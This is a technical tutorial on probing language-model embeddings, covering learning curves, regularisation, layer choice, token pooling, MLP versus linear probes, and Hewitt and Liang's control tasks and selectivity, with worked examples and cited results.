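A learning curve plots a probe's test score against the number of training examples, which shows whether the probe needs more data. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports these curves for linear probes on several language models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.823 with 90 examples, 0.885 with 225, 0.914 with 450 and 0.927 with 900. Doubling the examples from 450 to 900 added only 0.013, so more examples would probably have helped little.

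A curve that is still rising is weak evidence of what the encoder holds. A flat curve is better evidence, but it can start to rise later, as it did for Deng's MLP probes on paraphrase.

Larger encoders seem to need fewer labels. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits curves in which the number of labels $D$ and the number of model parameters $N$ matter only through the product $D\sqrt{N}$. By this rule, 1,000 labels on a model with 32 billion parameters bring a probe as far towards its ceiling as 2,000 labels on one with 8 billion.

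The learning curve is a better guide to the necessary training size than the formula Zhu and colleagues propose for calculating it in advance. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers and 65,536 examples, the formula puts the trained probe within 0.039 of the best possible accuracy. But it counts only $2^{32} \times 4{,}097$ possible probes, while a probe with 4,097 weights that can each take $2^{32}$ values has $2^{32 \times 4{,}097}$ possible settings. With that count the margin becomes 1.67, which is no limit because two accuracies can't differ by more than 1.

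If one class is rare, extra examples of the other class can help. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam detectors on 1 to 10 spam emails. Using 1,750 ordinary emails, rather than as many as there were spam emails, raised the AUROC of the five best probe types by 0.045 on average. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the benefit disappeared. Spam is easy for a language model to identify, so subtler properties may need more positive examples.

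Regularisation limits how closely a probe fits its training set. The usual method adds a penalty on large weights to the cross-entropy:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log q(t_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N$ is now the number of training examples. By Cover's count, a flat boundary can separate almost any labelling when the embedding has more dimensions than there are examples. Scaling up the weights of a separating probe then always lowers the cross-entropy, so without a penalty there is no best probe to find. *RAPTOR* (2026) recommends the penalty for this reason. If $\lambda$ is too small, the probe fits chance patterns, and if it is too large, the probe barely responds to the embedding.

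The value of $\lambda$ sometimes hardly matters. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, scores stayed stable as $\lambda$ rose from 10 to 10,000. But in *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders*, Dervishi, Videau and LeCun (2026) found that results on small datasets were very sensitive to $\lambda$, and they tried many values for each dataset.

Bad training settings can make a whole type of probe look worse than it is. Kramár and colleagues trained linear probes on public datasets with settings they had tuned for much larger probes. The linear probes' median AUROC was 0.81, against 0.94 for logistic regressions that an earlier study had fitted to the same model, Gemma-2-9B. On a dataset about virtue ethics, the scores were 0.67 and 0.99. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to their settings, though other differences between the two studies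 may have contributed.

The training examples may also be of the wrong kind. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets of deceptive answers. Its AUROC was 0.71, 0.87 and 0.61. Probes trained on those other datasets reached 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87 on new examples, even though they used the same layer of the same model and were limited to the 100 directions in which the role-play data varied most. The first probe's lower scores therefore came from its training data.

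### How noisy labels cap the score

Even a perfect probe will disagree with wrong labels. Suppose the annotators mislabel a share $\eta$ of the test cases at random. A probe with true accuracy $a$ matches the label if both are right or both are wrong, so with two classes its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\eta .$$

With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect probe scores 90% and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 82%.

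Annotator agreement gives an estimate of $\eta$. If two annotators each make independent errors at rate $\eta$, they agree on a share $A = (1-\eta)^2 + \eta^2$ of the cases. Solving for the ceiling $1-\eta$ gives

$$1-\eta = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2} .$$

If the annotators agree on 82% of cases, the ceiling is therefore 90%. As with the proposition counts in the previous section, the ceiling is higher than the agreement rate because both annotators' errors reduce agreement, but only one annotator's errors limit the probe's score. Taking the majority vote of three such annotators raises the ceiling to about 97%.

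Annotators' errors are seldom independent in practice. Annotators disagree most about borderline cases, and some of these, such as whether "not bad" counts as praise, may have no correct answer. Annotators can also agree because they made the same mistake, and then the formula gives too high a ceiling.

### Which layer to read

An intermediate layer often works better than the last layer, which is the default choice. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested the embeddings from every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Luck in picking the best of many layers is unlikely to explain average gains near 16%.

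Probes on the last layer can do worse than probes a few layers earlier, probably because the last layers specialise in the encoder's training task. BERT is trained to predict hidden words, so its last layers have to produce the information that identifies a specific word. Dervishi and colleagues fitted linear probes at several depths of a modern BERT with 239 million parameters. On a set of language-understanding tasks, the probes averaged 67.4 at the last layer and 70.2 three layers earlier. They then trained a similar encoder with a separate module to predict the hidden words, and probes on its last layer averaged 73.8. This fits the explanation, because the encoder's own last layers no longer had to make those predictions.

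Middle layers aren't always better, so the experimenter has to compare layers on validation data. The experimenter can also join the vectors from several layers and train one probe on all of them, as Wang and colleagues did in some of their grammar probes. A linear probe can still fit anything it could fit with one layer, because it can give the extra layers zero weight, but it has more weights to learn from the same labels.

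### Prompting a decoder before reading it

In a decoder, only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text, so many experimenters train their probes on that vector. But training only requires it to help predict the next token, not to summarise the text. After "The soup was not bad", the next token might be a full stop, and predicting that takes little information about the soup.

A prompt can change what the next token should be while the weights stay frozen. If the text sits inside a sentence that ends with "means in one word:", the model has to predict a one-word summary, so the last vector should contain the information for it.

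Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested this on Indian medical entrance exams. A frozen language model encoded each question and each possible answer separately, two small trained networks mapped them into a shared space, and the system chose the answer closest to the question. With Granite-4.2-3B, a small model from IBM, the plain last-token vector gave 37.5% accuracy on validation questions. Adding the one-word prompt, with no other change, raised accuracy to 50.1%. Without the prompt, lowering the small networks' learning rate raised it from 37.5% to 45.3%. The first result therefore underestimated these embeddings, both because the prompt was missing and because the learning rate was too high.

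Reading more layers brought no clear benefit. Adding a second layer to the prompted version changed the accuracy from 50.1% to 50.3%, and going from three layers to eight lowered it from 55.3% to 54.5%. The middle layer on its own gave 24.9%, about the same as guessing among four answers. Mantha didn't repeat that run with the lower learning rate, so the training may explain the low accuracy.

The gains were smaller on the test questions, whose answers overlapped less with the training set. All the changes together raised Granite's accuracy from 33.1% to 42.5%. The best model, Qwen3-8B, reached 46.0%, but only 34.9% on questions with words like "not" or "except". Mantha suspects that a question about what is not true of a topic has an embedding close to that topic, which favours the true answers.

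### Averaging away a single token

Mean pooling works well if many tokens carry the property and badly if only one does. Suppose that a single token, such as "not", reveals the label of a 50-token text, and that its score differs between the two classes by 4 standard deviations of the noise. A probe that reads only this token is right 97.7% of the time.

Averaging divides the difference by 50. It also shrinks the noise, but only by $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ if each token's noise is independent. The difference falls from 4 standard deviations to

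$$\frac{4/50}{1/\sqrt{50}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.57 ,$$

and the best possible accuracy falls to about 61%. That is close to the 60 out of 100 at the start of this section, even though the cue was almost perfectly readable before pooling. If all the tokens share some noise, such as the effect of the topic, averaging doesn't remove it and the result is worse. Real encoders soften the problem because attention copies information about "not" into the vectors of other tokens.

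The division by length is exact when two texts differ only in their last token, because a decoder gives the earlier tokens the same vectors in both texts. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirmed this on stored activations. The typical divisor was 17 to 20 for short factual statements and about 195 for film reviews.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared mean pooling with reading the last token in three models. Mean pooling lowered the AUROC for predicting whether an answer was truthful. For the sentiment of film reviews, it raised the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.015, which was not statistically significant. Sentiment usually runs through a whole review, which may explain why mean pooling did not lower the AUROC there.

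Attention pooling lets the probe learn which tokens to read. It computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j} \alpha_j\,(v \cdot x_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot x_j}}{\sum_i e^{\,q \cdot x_i}} ,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ and the probe learns both $q$ and $v$ (here a vector, not word valence). The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines what the probe reads from it. Mean pooling is the special case $q = 0$.

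The probe has to learn $q$ from the same labels, which can hurt its performance. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention pooling without class balancing did consistently worse than averaging on two datasets of model answers. One suggested reason is that when positive examples are rare, training does little to make the probe find the tokens that matter.

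### Very long inputs

In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues found that the method of combining tokens can matter a lot. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks hidden in huge collections of code. Similar harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
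| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The two linear probes differ only in how they combine the token scores. Both learn their weights with ordinary averaging, but after training, the second uses the highest moving average along the text. The information was therefore linearly readable near the attack, and averaging over the whole prompt obscured it. However, when the highest value is used, any harmless passage can cause a false alarm. If one position in a million scored too high by accident, about 59% of prompts with 900,000 tokens would contain at least one such position.

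Attention pooling also dilutes the signal, because its weights must add up to one. Suppose one token's $q \cdot x_j$ exceeds all the others by 3.9. That token gets half the weight in a text of 50 tokens, since $e^{3.9} \approx 49$, but only about 0.005% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

For further tests, Kramár and colleagues chose a version that applies attention within sliding windows of 10 tokens and keeps the highest result. Each token in an attack then shares attention weight with only nine others, and a single odd token is less likely to cause an alarm. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

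A probe's design mattered much more than its random starting point. Replacing the mean-pooled linear probe with the best designs cut a weighted test error from about 6% to under 3%. Picking the best of 100 random starting points typically lowered it by only 0.3 percentage points. But no design was best on every kind of input, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the labels.

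### What an MLP probe adds

An MLP probe can combine features nonlinearly, so if it clearly outperforms a well-trained linear probe on new inputs, that suggests the property is available only in nonlinear form. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) uses the difference between the two probes' scores to measure how nonlinear an encoding is.

The gap between MLP and linear probes also depends on the amount of data. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) probed language models for mathematical misconceptions. With 565 examples, MLP probes did worse than linear probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. On a different dataset with 15,384 examples, they did better in all 12, though their F1 scores were at most 0.032 higher. A small or negative gap can therefore mean that the MLP probe had too little data. If both probes are at chance, the gap is close to zero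 and does not show how the encoder stores the property.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, defines a "probe gap" that is easy to mistake for this measure:

$$\Delta(\ell) = A_{\text{mlp}}(\ell) - A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) ,$$

where $\ell$ is the layer. $A_{\text{lin}}$ doesn't come from a trained linear probe. Billa takes the hidden state at layer $\ell$, applies the model's own final output step, and checks whether the correct answer gets the highest score. For $A_{\text{mlp}}$, a trained MLP first adjusts the hidden state.

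On geography prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", the best scores in Gemma-2-2B were 0.280 without the MLP and 1.000 with it, a gap of 0.720. The gap mostly measures how far the information is from the form that the model's output step uses. It doesn't show that geography is stored nonlinearly. At one layer, a trained linear correction alone raised the score from 0.260 to 0.698, and Billa's trained logistic regression probe exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer. The gap is still suited to Billa's purpose, which is to predict whether adding a direction to the hidden state will change the model's answer.

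Gemma itself gave the expected answer to only 60.1% of these prompts, so to score perfectly, the MLP must have learned part of the task from its training examples, even if only which kinds of word count as answers. More generally, a strong enough probe may itself compute the property. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) used linear probes for this reason, although MLP probes led to the same conclusions in preliminary tests.

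The objection is right for polarity. When an MLP probe succeeds on an embedding containing only $v$ and $n$, its success shows that both are present, but the probe does the multiplication. A researcher therefore can't tell from its score whether the encoder had already combined them.

Running the same probe on simpler inputs helps separate the probe's contribution from the representation's. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looked for spatial relations in CLIP's text encoder. In an early layer, an MLP probe scored up to 0.214 on the study's measure, well above a linear probe's score. But the same MLP scored 0.218 on word counts, which don't use the encoder, and a linear probe on word counts scored 0.359.

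## How do control tasks show what a probe reads?

A control task keeps the inputs of the real task but replaces the labels with random ones, so nothing the encoder has learned about language can help predict them. If a probe still predicts the random labels on new text, it must be identifying particular words and applying the label it memorised for each. Part of its score on the real task could then come from the same kind of memorisation. The method suits properties of single words. Whole sentences rarely recur, so a control for a sentence-level property needs random labels that depend on something that does recur, such as the topic or a position in the text.

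### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's high accuracy means that the encoder represents a property or only that the probe has learned the task. An encoder's vectors usually identify the words of a text, so a flexible probe with enough examples could learn almost any labelling of those words. For example, a probe that identified each word and assigned its most common part-of-speech tag would label most of a newspaper correctly, whether or not the encoder represents grammar.

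To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang draw one random label for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary. Every occurrence of the word then gets this label, whatever the sentence. In the real task "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it has the same arbitrary tag everywhere. The random tags come from the same set of 45 as the real ones and occur about as often, so blind guessing pays equally well in both tasks. The experimenter trains a probe of the same design on the same vectors with these labels, and calculates

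$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Giving every single occurrence its own random label would not work, because even a probe that fitted all of those labels would have to guess on new text. With one label per word, whatever the probe memorises in training carries over to new sentences, and it has to guess only on words that the training text lacked. If a share $s$ of the test words occurred in training, and guessing is right with probability $g$ on the rest, the ceiling on control accuracy is

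$$s + (1-s)\,g .$$

An example with five adjectives is small enough to work through by hand. The real task is to predict each word's valence, and a coin flip sets each word's control label.

| Word | In training text | Real label (valence) | Control label (coin flip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | yes | + | − |
| happy | yes | + | + |
| bad | yes | − | + |
| sad | yes | − | − |
| dull | no | − | + |

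Suppose each word occurs twice in the test text, once after "not". Both occurrences have the same labels, because neither the word's valence nor its coin flip depends on context. A lookup probe, which maps each word to its label, gets the eight familiar occurrences right and guesses on the two occurrences of "dull". It averages 90% on both tasks, which is the ceiling for the control task (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), so its selectivity is zero.

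A probe that can read only valence gets all ten real labels right. Valence doesn't help on the control task, because each valence is paired with one plus and one minus among the training words. The probe averages 50% there, so its selectivity is 50 points.

Many probes are flexible enough both to read valence for the real task and to memorise words for the control. One that scored 100% on the real task and 90% on the control would have a selectivity of only 10 points, even if it had memorised nothing in the real task. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe could have relied on recognising words, but not that it did. The next section covers further objections from Pimentel and colleagues.

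### Part of speech in ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tried control tasks on ELMo, an encoder from 2018 that runs two layers of recurrent networks over a sentence in both directions. They trained probes to predict part-of-speech tags from the first layer's vectors for about 40,000 newspaper sentences.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
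| Linear, limited to 10 weighted sums | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task, part-of-speech tagging, but by 21.6 points on the control task. Its small advantage on part of speech could therefore easily come from memorising words. The linear probe can memorise too, since it learned arbitrary tags for thousands of words well enough to be right 71% of the time.

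The number of weights doesn't explain these differences. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 coordinates, so the MLP with 10 hidden units and the linear probe limited to 10 weighted sums each have about 10,700 weights, excluding offsets. But the MLP scored 80.6% on the control task and the linear probe 64.0%. Even the unrestricted linear probe, with more than four times as many weights, memorised less than the small MLP. The ReLU apparently helps a lot in telling words apart.

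Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs and found that the two kinds also made different mistakes. The MLPs were better at separating adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", but they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The linear probes made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detects signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combines them itself. If so, the probe creates the combined category, and its output is a poorer guide to what ELMo represents. However, they examined the errors only qualitatively and did not test this explanation.

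### Which restrictions make a probe selective

Shrinking the hidden layer worked best for part of speech, raising the MLP's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 while lowering accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on only 4,000 or 400 sentences also helped, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a separate label for each word. Penalizing large weights could help too, but only at some strengths, which the experimenter has to search for.

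Dropout, which sets randomly chosen inputs or hidden units to zero during training, was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, but it didn't make the part-of-speech MLPs more selective. Selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. Stopping training early made little difference for part of speech either. Experimenters usually choose such settings to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but a probe that memorises words already has a small gap, because the same words appear in the test sentences.

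Hewitt and Liang's other task was to find each word's head, the word it depends on in the sentence's grammatical structure. In "the soup was cold", for example, "the" depends on "soup". For the control, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, under which its head was always the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. They replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their coordinates.

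| Probe | Finding the head | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| The same with a penalty on large weights | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's discussion gives 16.7 as the bilinear probe's selectivity without dropout, but that figure belongs to the version with dropout.)

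The MLP with one hidden layer learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than the grammar, but its 92.3% still has some value. An MLP with two hidden layers, restricted to improve its selectivity, still reached 92.8%, against 91.0% for the best bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that a bilinear probe can't extract some of the information about sentence structure. An experimenter who insisted on the most selective probe would miss that information.

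### Why ELMo's layers swap places

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. The control task points to another explanation. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with a baseline that runs a recurrent network with random, untrained weights over ELMo's ordinary word vectors. The linear probes scored as follows:

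| Vectors | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe on layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate than the probe on layer 2, but 5.4 points less selective. Layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can identify the word from it more easily. A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, which may explain the small lead in accuracy. The word is harder to identify from layer 2, so the probe there, which still reaches 96.6% accuracy, probably gets more of its score from how the layer represents grammar in context.

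Layer 2 of ELMo beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points in part-of-speech accuracy, but words are much easier to identify from the untrained network's vectors, by about 10 points on the control task. The probe on the untrained network seems to reach similar accuracy by relying more on word identity. The small accuracy gap is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's training added almost nothing about part of speech by that layer.

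The more accurate layer is sometimes also the more selective one. With the bilinear probe for finding heads, layer 1 was about five points more accurate than layer 2 and also slightly more selective.

### When nothing recurs

The original control task is uninformative for polarity, which belongs to a phrase or a sentence. Suppose an experimenter flips a coin to label each of 4,000 training reviews and 872 test reviews. However much a probe memorises about the training reviews, it can't predict the random labels of the test reviews, so every probe, weak or powerful, will score about 50%. Selectivity is then just the real accuracy minus about 50 points, which the experimenter could have worked out without running the control task. Belinkov noted in 2021 that control tasks suit word-level properties and that it was less clear how to apply them to sentences.

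Recent papers still report controls of this kind. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probed small networks for properties including parity, which is either yes or no for each sequence. For its control, it shuffled the labels between whole sequences. The real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time, and the control probes between 49.8% and 50.2%. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual benchmark a random answer letter from A to D. It found a selectivity above 25 points and concluded that the probe's capacity didn't explain its success. But if the test questions are new to the probe, it would score about 25% on random letters even with unlimited capacity.

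Such a control can still expose a faulty experiment. If a probe predicts coin-flip labels better than chance, information about the test labels has leaked into training, for example because the same item is in both the training and test sets. *Excess Separability* requires a random-label run for this reason.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes on Pythia, a family of small open language models, at 19 points during the models' training. Some probes predicted a number, such as how common a word or a pair of words is, and their training and test sets shared no words or pairs. Wang and colleagues scored these probes by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The control probes' $R^2$ was negative throughout. Because selectivity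 is the real score minus the control score, it came out above the real score, and for some properties above 1, the score of a perfect probe.

### Choosing something that recurs

A useful control for sentences ties the random label to a unit that occurs in both the training and the test set. The unit should be something the probe might be detecting instead of the property. For film reviews, the unit could be the film, because good films get mostly good reviews and a probe could predict a review's sentiment by recognising the film. All reviews of the same film then get the same random label. The unit could also be the template for sentences built from templates, or a range of lengths for texts that vary widely in length.

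Wang and colleagues used a control task for subject–verb agreement. Their probe had to predict from the text before a verb whether the verb would be singular or plural. After "the soups on the menu", for example, the verb should be plural, although the nearest noun is singular. For the control, they assigned each final token a random label, so every text ending in "menu" had the same label.

On the real task, always guessing the more common answer was right 66.9% of the time, while guessing from the last token alone was right 84.7% of the time. The second figure is probably so high because, in all of these sentences, at least one noun that differed from the subject in number came between the subject and the verb. A singular noun just before the verb therefore often means that the subject is plural. A probe that scored 85% on these sentences would look impressive next to the 67% baseline,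 but it might be reading only the last word.

### Controls for position

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used a token's position as the recurring unit. They had two language models solve problems step by step and saved the hidden state of every token the models wrote. They then asked each model the same question again, told it to answer without any steps, and replaced its last hidden state before the answer with one of the saved states. Some saved states made the model answer correctly and others did not. They trained a linear probe to predict, from a saved state alone, whether it would make the model answer correctly.

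States from early in the written solution have a higher success rate than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by estimating a state's position in the solution and predicting the usual success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to measure this. One kind learned a fixed random label for each position. The other learned the real labels after they were shuffled among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but made the labels otherwise random. The table gives the average AUROC over 25 reasoning tasks.

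| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The control that gives each position a random label is close to Hewitt and Liang's design, and it measures how well a probe can tell positions apart. The control with shuffled labels is more relevant because it measures how much a probe gains from the real success rates at each position. That gain is very small, about 0.05 above guessing for Llama, so position explains only a small part of the real score.

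Position here means the number of tokens since the start, and the solutions differ in length, so the fortieth token may be near the end of one solution and near the beginning of another. A probe that detects whether the model has already written its answer, for example, might pass both controls. A control removes only the confound it was designed to remove. Detecting a property that has the same labels as the real one throughout the data (label aliasing) requires other tests.

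### A classifier that sees only the surface

Another control tests how well the real labels can be predicted without the encoder. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a classifier on the frequencies of three- to five-character strings in its scenarios. It also used a shuffled-label control and a probe on 64 random weighted sums of the hidden state. If the character-string classifier does as well as the probe being tested, the probe's score is no evidence of inference by the language model. The study of propositions in an earlier section used token counts for the same purpose.

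This baseline matters most when the labels only record which of two collections a text came from. In *Excess Separability*, the probe is trained to separate benchmark questions that may have leaked into a model's training data from reference questions that the model cannot have seen. Any difference in topic, style or date will also separate them. The paper notes that on several datasets for this purpose, a classifier that did not use the model did well because the "unseen" texts were newer.

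*Excess Separability* therefore extends the control task to two parts, a run with random labels and the strongest classifier the analyst can build from surface differences. The surface classifier gets character strings, text length, the share of digits and punctuation, the average of the model's input vectors before any processing, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text. Subtracting this classifier's accuracy from the probe's should then leave the model's own contribution.

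In simulations, that subtraction raised many false alarms when the surface classifier had many features. With no leak, a test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. It did so 3% of the time with 96 features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. With more features and the same number of examples, the classifier had more weights to estimate and estimated them less well. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, which increased the probe's apparent lead and made a clean model look contaminated.

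The paper's remedy is to test how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer instead of how high it is. The layers get weights $w_\ell$ that add up to zero, so the surface classifier's accuracy $B$ drops out of the sum:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell - B) = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,A_\ell ,$$

where $A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$. Surface differences can themselves be easier to read in some layers than in others, so the method also subtracts the pattern it finds between two halves of the reference set. On real models that correction proved noisier than the effect under test. The one significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once the calculation included the correction's own uncertainty. The method didn't flag models that researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions either, so passing it is no proof that a model is clean.

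### Six successes that a control ruled out

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that, when added to a language model's hidden state, make the model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite. To test whether the hidden states already contain the answers before anyone adds the vector, Nadaf trained MLP probes to predict the answers in six models on twelve tasks. A probe got credit if the right answer was among its ten most probable tokens. None of the test inputs appeared in the probes' training data.

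On one task, naming the usual colour of an object, the probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 in all six models. For the control, Nadaf gave each object a random colour from the same list. Probes trained on these random colours scored between 0.88 and 0.99, at least as high as the real probes. Nadaf required a selectivity (the real score minus the control score) of at least 0.05, so the probes failed in all six models despite their high scores.

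The control scores were high because the task has only about eight colours, so a probe that ignores the object and lists the common colours nearly always has the right one among its ten guesses. Memorising objects could not have helped, because the test objects were new and their random colours were unpredictable. The control therefore mainly showed how high chance was. Where chance was lower, successful probes could pass the same check. On naming a word's category in one version of Gemma 2, the real probe scored 0.94 and the control 0.17.

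The evidence doesn't fully support Nadaf's conclusion that none of the decoders could recover an object's colour from the hidden states. If guessing already scores about 0.9, a probe that reads colours well will score nearly the same as one that reads nothing. Counting only the most probable answer would have been a fairer test.

### What a control adds when the real score is low

People usually run control tasks to check a probe's success, but control tasks can also help explain a failure. If a probe does badly on the real labels and well on the control labels, training worked well enough for it to learn something from these vectors. That makes a bug, a bad learning rate or a shortage of examples a less likely cause of the failure.

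Wang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each word's distance from its head and its depth, the number of steps from the top of the sentence's grammatical tree. Selectivity was negative for both properties in both models, at all 19 points in training. The probes could identify the word from its vector, and so predict its random label, more accurately than they could predict its distance or depth. The training procedure could clearly find information in these vectors, but the linear probes recovered less about distance and depth, which depend on the rest of the sentence.

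In the extreme case, the toy example of "not bad", the embedding holds only word valence $v$ and negation sign $n$, and the four phrases are equally common. For the control, one coin flip sets the label for "good" and another sets the label for "bad", whether or not "not" comes first. A linear probe can read these labels perfectly from $v$. On polarity, logistic regression learns zero weights and can only guess, so its selectivity is about −50 points. Since the probe can learn the control labels, adjusting the learning rate further won't help. The control doesn't show whether the embedding lacks a factor of polarity or holds both factors without their product. Separate probes for plain and negated phrases can distinguish these cases.

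A good control score doesn't completely rule out a problem with the probe's training. Word identity probably accounts for much of the variation between vectors, while a subtle property may account for very little. A strong penalty on large weights could then keep the probe from learning the subtle property but barely affect the control score. The control probe may also need less data than the real one if only a few units recur.

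When the probe and the control both score low, comparing them doesn't show whether the probe was trained well. On one task about judging causes, Mehrafarin and Konstas's probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.524, and the control with a random label per position had about 0.545. The other 24 tasks are better evidence that the training was sound, because the same procedure reached AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.93 on them.

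A low control score may also be due more to the vectors than to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a part-of-speech control task on a model with random weights, and control accuracy dropped substantially for all three of its probing methods. But in Hewitt and Liang's study, the untrained network gave the highest control accuracy, perhaps because it still used ELMo's trained word vectors. In both studies, how well a probe could learn the arbitrary labels depended on how easily it could tell the words apart in the vectors it received.

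## Is selectivity the right measure?

Selectivity shows how much a probe could have gained by memorising words. It doesn't show how much information a representation contains or how easy that information is to extract, and always choosing the most selective probe may mean rejecting a more accurate one. Description length is a better measure of ease of extraction because it reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the final errors. Comparison with a randomly weighted encoder shows what training contributed, and conditional probing shows what an embedding adds to a simple baseline.

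### The case for the best-scoring probe

Hewitt and Liang suggested that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation it is trained on. They therefore asked whether an accurate probe reflects the representation or has just learned the task.

Pimentel and colleagues called this a "false dichotomy". In their view, the aim is to estimate mutual information, and a better probe always brings the estimate closer to the true value. Any information the probe uses to reach its score on new text must have been in the vectors. They therefore argue that experimenters should always use the best-scoring probe, however large it is.

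Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the control task itself. It gives each word the same random tag everywhere, which removes the ambiguity of words like "love". Selectivity also penalises memorisation, although learning a language involves memorising many words. Hewitt and Liang had found mistakes in their MLP probes, but Pimentel and colleagues replied that the more accurate probe is less likely to mislead overall. That reply is weak for part of speech, where the MLP led by only 0.1 points, but stronger for finding a word's head, where the MLPs were clearly better.

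### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues proposed changing the probe's input instead of its labels. Their control function $c$ recovers the word from its embedding and returns a fixed vector for that word, which removes the effect of context. The gain is the information lost in this step:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

The estimated gain can be negative even though the true gain can't, because the estimate is the difference between two probes' cross-entropies, and the probe on the full embedding may do worse.

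Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fixed word vectors from fastText and with fixed word vectors that the probe learned from the labelled data alone. The table gives the remaining uncertainty in bits. A dependency label, such as "subject", names the link between a word and its head.

| Task | BERT | fastText | Learned word vectors | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
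| Part of speech, Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
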